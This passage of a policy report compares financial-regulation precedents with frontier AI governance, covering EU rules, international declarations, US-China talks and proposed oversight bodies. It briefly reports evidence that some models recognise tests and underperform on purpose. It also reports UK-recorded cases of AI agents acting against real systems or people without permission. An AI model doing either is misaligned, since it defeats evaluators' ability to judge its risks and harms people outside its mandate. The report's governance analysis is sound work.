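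Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so access to the European market depends on compliance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model, though developers do not need its approval before release.

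Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. An EU amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), but did not delay the duties on frontier models.

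### Declarations and the supply accord

On 22 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's proposal, 21 countries and the EU jointly called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards.

France followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which was open to companies as well as countries. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not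 sign.

The following week, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. The accord concerns who can obtain or disrupt the technology, and does not set a safety standard for models.

### China's proposals and the talks with Washington

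Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Officials check mainly for political content, which is one reason other countries have not treated the Chinese system as a safety standard.

Abroad, China has proposed institutions with a wide membership. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for every country to have an equal say. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The accompanying plan favoured open-source models, help for developing countries and the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance. Xi repeated the proposal for the organization to Asian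 and Pacific leaders that autumn.

Direct talks between the United States and China have covered narrower topics. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Washington was exploring a hotline to prevent AI incidents from escalating, according to *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026). Xi visited the White House that month, and the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

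Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

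## What the financial record implies for AI

The American and British supervisors who published a capital rule in 1987 wanted foreign banks to change, whereas a US frontier AI standard would mostly bind American companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable models, though people everywhere bear the risks. Congress could therefore cover much of the field with an ordinary domestic law, which it has not passed. The United States would need other governments' help to reach Chinese developers and any company that moved abroad.

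### The six conditions applied to AI

Hardly anyone has tested the six conditions from the financial cases on AI. The table separates published arguments from inferences based on finance.

| Condition | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Market others could not forgo | Strong for chips, weaker for models | Published for chips, inference for models |
| Simple, measurable rule | For a model's size, not for its safety | Published |
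| Capable supervisor at home | No | Published |
| Second major centre on side | The EU has its own law | Inference |
| Believable threat to access | Too drastic so far | Inference |
| Forum with a voice for others | Exists, but writes no rules | Inference |

In finance the United States controlled access to customers and to dollar payments, but in AI it mainly controls supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system modelled on nuclear inspections and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a country could import advanced AI chips only if it followed an international agency's safeguards. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

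American AI models are easier to replace than dollar clearing was in 1988, when a large international bank had no substitute for it. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, though with less than the 10^26 calculations that Schwab and colleagues treat as the threshold for frontier models, and Chinese developers offer others. A country that lost access to American models would have to use weaker ones.

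The easiest thing to measure about a model is the number of calculations used to train it. South Korea and a Chinese standards framework both use about 10^26 as a marker, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The EU uses 10^25. But these thresholds measure a model's size, and they go out of date, whereas the Basel minimum of 8% has stayed the same since 1988. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of calculations fell as fast, matching a model that took 10^26 in 2026 would take 10^25 in 2028 and 10^24 in 2030.

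Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness and bias in language models as their test case. They concluded that traditional standards bodies should stick to well-established issues and leave the newest technical ones to partner organisations. If they are right, the AI rules that spread most easily will cover problems that experts already understand, which are unlikely to be the most dangerous.

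The clearest gap is the lack of a supervisor. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls can require companies to report AI incidents or punish those that do not. By Bach and Newman's measure, a body without legal power has no influence abroad, however good its staff.

In July 2026 the US seemed close to creating an AI supervisor. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, titled an article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under the plan described in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC would have overseen an industry-funded body, because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The SEC has legal power but little experience with frontier models, so it too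 would have started with a low score. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted something stronger, an agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, but the government has created neither body.

In 1987 Britain, the second major financial centre, already had a system like the American one. But the EU now has binding AI duties where the United States has voluntary ones, so it has little reason to adopt a weaker American standard. Accounting may be the better precedent, since the SEC accepted international standards after the EU had chosen them.

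European rules could also spread through companies. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add the European paperwork only for European customers, at little cost. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. Both may be right about different duties, in which case Europe's rules on the model would spread to other markets but its documentation rules would not.

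The June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed that the US government can cut off foreign users overnight. But Americans lost the models too, so other governments may doubt that it would cut them off often. The threat of a smaller penalty would be more believable. Under the June executive order, the government can help choose which partners get a model early, and it could reserve early access for countries whose developers take the same tests. However, a month's delay might not be enough to make a parliament change its law.

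The network of AI safety institutes is the obvious forum. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships: the governments that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI, those governments plus China, and all countries. In the Basel talks, Japan and France signed after changing the text. A US-led standard would attract fewer governments if they could not change its text.

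### Four rules on Simmons's grid

Simmons drew up the grid for finance, so the placements of the four AI rules in this table are inferences.

| Rule | Do others gain by copying? | Harm to the United States if they refuse | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mostly yes | High | Copy, often without enforcing |
| Security of model weights | Yes, if they host American models | High | Hosts copy, rivals and open developers refuse |
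| Incident reporting | Little | Moderate | Exchange on equal terms, with some pressure |
| Limits on automated AI research | No, they gain by refusing | High | Refuse, unless rivals stop too |

A customer cannot inspect a model, much as a lender in London could not inspect a bank's loans in Bangkok. Customers could learn something from a recognised test result, so developers in other countries would gain by having one. The drawback is delay, because a competitor that skips a 30-day test can release its model a month earlier. Customers' trust is probably worth a month's delay to a company that sells to banks and governments, but it may not be to one that gives its model away. A refusal to test could do the United States a lot of harm, since a model that helps with cyberattacks works equally well from any country, and this puts testing in the same cell as bank capital.

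Governments already seem to be copying the form of testing, in conditions that favor mock compliance. GCSP lists tests or safeguards in China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, though its Chinese and Emirati examples include the frameworks of a laboratory and a company. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

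A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes far less computing power than creating one. No one can recall stolen weights, so weak security abroad could harm the United States a great deal. Countries that want American companies to use their data centres have a reason to copy an American security rule, just as countries whose banks wanted New York branches had a reason to improve supervision after the BCCI scandal. A government that hopes to steal weights has the opposite incentive, and a developer that publishes its weights has no need to guard them.

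The United States would also have to improve security at its own AI companies first. In 2024 Belfield cited a RAND study that defines five levels of security, and reported that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees.

Incident reports mostly help people other than the company that files them. A method that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors'. The company that reports gets the bad publicity, and no customer pays more because a country has a reporting law. Incident reporting resembles information sharing between securities regulators, where reciprocity achieved more than Simmons expected.

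Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. A study that Schwab and colleagues cite compared California's law with the EU's and found that the two laws differ even in the kinds of harm they cover. It also found no duty to report near misses. Companies and institutes would have plenty to report. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents acting against real systems or people without permission. Regulators could copy IOSCO's entry test and admit a country to the incident exchange only if its law lets a public authority obtain the records.

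Limits on automated AI research are most like money laundering rules, because each country that stops the research makes continuing it more valuable for the rest. They also don't fit Simmons's assumption that the dominant financial centre keeps its rule even if no other country follows, because the United States might well abandon a limit that let China overtake it.

Such a limit would also be the hardest to check, because the research happens inside a company and no product crosses a border. Mehta notes that even the EU's Act largely leaves out tools that a company builds only for itself. In September, OpenAI proposed shared ways to measure how much research AI systems do, but did not propose a limit. Other countries would have less reason to refuse shared measurement, because it would do little to reduce their lead.

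### Where AI differs from banking, and the replies

An auditor can check a bank's capital, and investors reprice the bank every day. Mehta concedes that no comparable accounting or market exists for an AI company's safety. The Basel negotiators arguably lacked a good measure too, since they chose 8% without a calculation and let countries count different things as capital. A test of a model also has an advantage over an inspection of loans, because an outsider can rerun it. These points help explain how a crude AI standard could spread, but not how it would make anyone safer. Mehta cites evidence that some models recognise tests and underperform on purpose, a problem that does not arise when inspecting loans.

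The lack of an American AI supervisor could be temporary. Congress gave the bank agencies explicit power over capital only in 1983, about five years before the Accord. But those agencies already had examiners inside the banks, and Congress had leverage because the administration needed it to approve money for the IMF. The nearest equivalent to that leverage in AI is that companies want one set of rules. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls this a legitimate business concern and compares it to the American dispute over conflicting state laws. Congress could offer the companies a single national rule in return for real supervision.

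China is a harder problem than Japan was in 1987, when Japan was an ally whose banks needed access to New York and London. China is a rival, and the United States already restricts Chinese purchases of advanced chips, so Washington has less left to withhold. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why AI companies abroad would submit to American approval.

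Rivals do share some interests, however. Trager and colleagues argue that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to prevent a global catastrophe and to stop smaller groups from gaining the means to threaten them. In May 2026 Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. China admitted American audit inspectors in 2022, when its companies stood to lose American investors. The United States had made a single demand, and inspectors could check whether China met it, so the case is better evidence that rivals can make narrow agreements than that they can share a rulebook.

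Companies could also avoid a rule by training models abroad or by releasing them for anyone to download. Supervisors covered foreign lending by applying the Basel rules to a bank's whole group, and an AI rule could likewise cover an American developer's training in foreign data centres. For foreign developers, Trager and colleagues propose that each country license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbid those data centres to serve unlicensed companies.

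Downloadable models are harder to control because, once a developer publishes the weights, people can use the model without going through any company. Any rule therefore has to apply before publication, and it would mostly just delay access to similar capabilities. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already widely available. Even a few months' delay could be useful if the operators of power grids and hospitals use the time to repair weaknesses that the model can find.

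Finally, other governments have reason to doubt that the United States would keep its own rule. The country agreed to the last part of Basel III in 2017 and proposed large departures from it in 2026. Biden's order on AI lasted about fifteen months. Mehta concludes that a scheme resting on one president's order is fragile. Mehta adds that even the rules for labelling financial firms as systemically important changed direction, because regulators tightened them in 2023 and proposed to partly undo this in 2026.

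Other countries kept Basel's central capital ratio while the United States was late in adopting the rest of the rules, because investors use that ratio to compare banks. An AI testing standard might survive an American withdrawal for a similar reason, if customers had come to expect the test results. A limit on automated research would not have that support from customers.

### Designs that borrow from finance

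Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license the largest training projects, the companies behind them and big data centres. The organisation would check that the country's laws meet a minimum standard and that officials can enforce them, much as FATF does. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's safety oversight falls short of the international standard.

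In the strictest version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Governments normally have to agree to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave the job to others. Under this version, the punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it. Altman's forum, which Axios compares to the nuclear inspectorate, would also certify countries.

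The import ban is the weakest step because customs officers cannot tell which AI model was used to design a product. Officials can turn away an aircraft because it has to land, but they could not identify a brake that a carmaker in a certified country had designed with a model from an uncertified one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. FATF avoids the problem because foreign banks check payments to protect themselves. The nearest equivalents in AI are chip makers and cloud computing companies, so restrictions on exports look more workable than those on imports. Trager and colleagues also warn that if one large market left, others might follow, which makes the strictest version the most exposed to a change of policy in Washington.

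Ho and colleagues describe four possible institutions. The one closest to the financial bodies, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from countries' own reports, through FATF-style reviews of their laws, to inspections of large data centres. The organisation could reward members with computing power or access to advanced models.

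This plan is weakest on the reasons for joining. Ho and colleagues write that many states adopt FATF's standards because they see them as in their own interest, but countries also complied because foreign banks pulled back from those FATF had listed. Without penalties, an AI organisation would probably sign up the willing countries and then stall, as IOSCO did before 2013, when 28 eligible members had still not signed. Rewarding members with access to AI models is also risky, as Ho and colleagues recognise, because the models members would most want could be dangerous to spread.

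The legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner wrote a case study of the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board and FATF for Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons for AI. Skinner judges that soft law backed by peer review has coordinated principles and ideas fairly well, but that FATF has had more trouble than Basel securing compliance, partly because money laundering happens in far more places than large international banks do business. Compliance would likewise be easier to secure with an AI rule for a handful of developers than with one for everyone who uses their models.

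Skinner sees accountability as the weak point of rule-making by supervisors. Unelected officials write standards that often become law, and the public can rarely find out who sits on the working groups. The stricter the standard, the more likely lawmakers are to object, as in the US fight over the Basel endgame. A more basic problem for AI is that the United States has no AI regulator to send to the meetings.

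Mehta's plan borrows the most from Basel III. It covers models that companies use internally, often before release. Companies would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass warnings to teams responsible for defence. Riskier models would need larger safety buffers, meaning more testing, outside audits and tighter limits on what the model can access. Mehta also adapts the surcharge on the largest banks, the extra capital that banks build up in credit booms, public disclosures, plans for winding up a failing bank, and supervisors' in-house expertise.

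Mehta bases the buffers on three numbers:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies the computing power behind a model's training by two factors between 0 and 1, for how independently the model can act and how many systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 10^26 calculations, with factors of 0.8 and 0.5, scores 4 × 10^25.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts expert testing, with less weight for testers who depend on the company or have little access. On Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can see inside the model and as 200 if they can only send it questions.
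- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

The scoring is the weakest step, because a company has as much reason to understate its scores as banks had to understate risk in their models. Mehta proposes a standard scoring table that, like Basel's output floor, limits how far a company can lower its own result. Even with honest scores, both factors compare a model with the most independent or most widely used one so far, so if every company's models became more independent at the same pace, their factors would stay the same. The measure could then miss part of the industry-wide build-up of risk that Mehta wants it to catch, unless the plan's separate tests of dangerous abilities picked it up. Unlike a bank's capital, hours of testing also cannot cover losses after they happen, and Mehta acknowledges that no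 equivalent of a central bank could step in after a failure.

### Capture, exclusion and the alternatives to US leadership

All of these designs need the companies' knowledge. Trager and colleagues note that a small number of private organisations hold most of the technical expertise for writing standards. Two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, and Ho, who led a separate paper, worked at Google DeepMind. Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is therefore a risk from the beginning. In finance, companies gained mostly through details such as the 2004 charge on short-term credit lines, which American supervisors halved after banks complained. Rules can also protect large companies by costing more than small ones can afford, so Mehta would scale the duties to a developer's capabilities.

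Brookings would accept the companies' offer of a US-led standards body, but only if governments and civil society take part and the rules are enforceable. It cites FATF and Basel as models, though it wrongly dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. Enforcement could also be abused. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to watch companies' capabilities or to punish companies that fall out of favour, and the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. A supervisor created by statute, whose decisions courts could review, would protect better against both unenforceable rules and government abuse than a private body or an executive order.

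Countries without frontier developers have a different complaint. According to Schwab and colleagues, they have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, and none was African. Yet Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions in the study. Poorer countries adopted the Basel rules even though they were excluded from negotiating them, and their exclusion left many with rules that suited their banks badly.

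Trager and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff, and its board could reserve seats for countries with and without frontier developers. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks countries without frontier developers would do better to regulate how people use AI at home. They control domestic use, but regulating it would not protect them from a dangerous model that someone runs in another country.

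A United Nations body could answer the complaint about exclusion more fully, and China has called for a global organisation open to every country. Governments might also find its rules easier to defend at home than American rules. But Trager and colleagues doubt that the permanent members of the Security Council agree on AI as they did on keeping nuclear weapons from other states, and suggest a minimum standard for everyone with stricter rules among allies. The Basel experience supports this split, because poorer countries coped much better with the simple 1988 Accord than with its successors.

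An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development. The United States could start with its allies on testing and the security of weights, and expect many others to follow. But an agreement among allies to limit automated research would be of little use, because China could gain the most by refusing. The United States and China would also need a way to check on each other without giving away secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might let inspectors look closely at large training runs without exposing what a company knows. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing.
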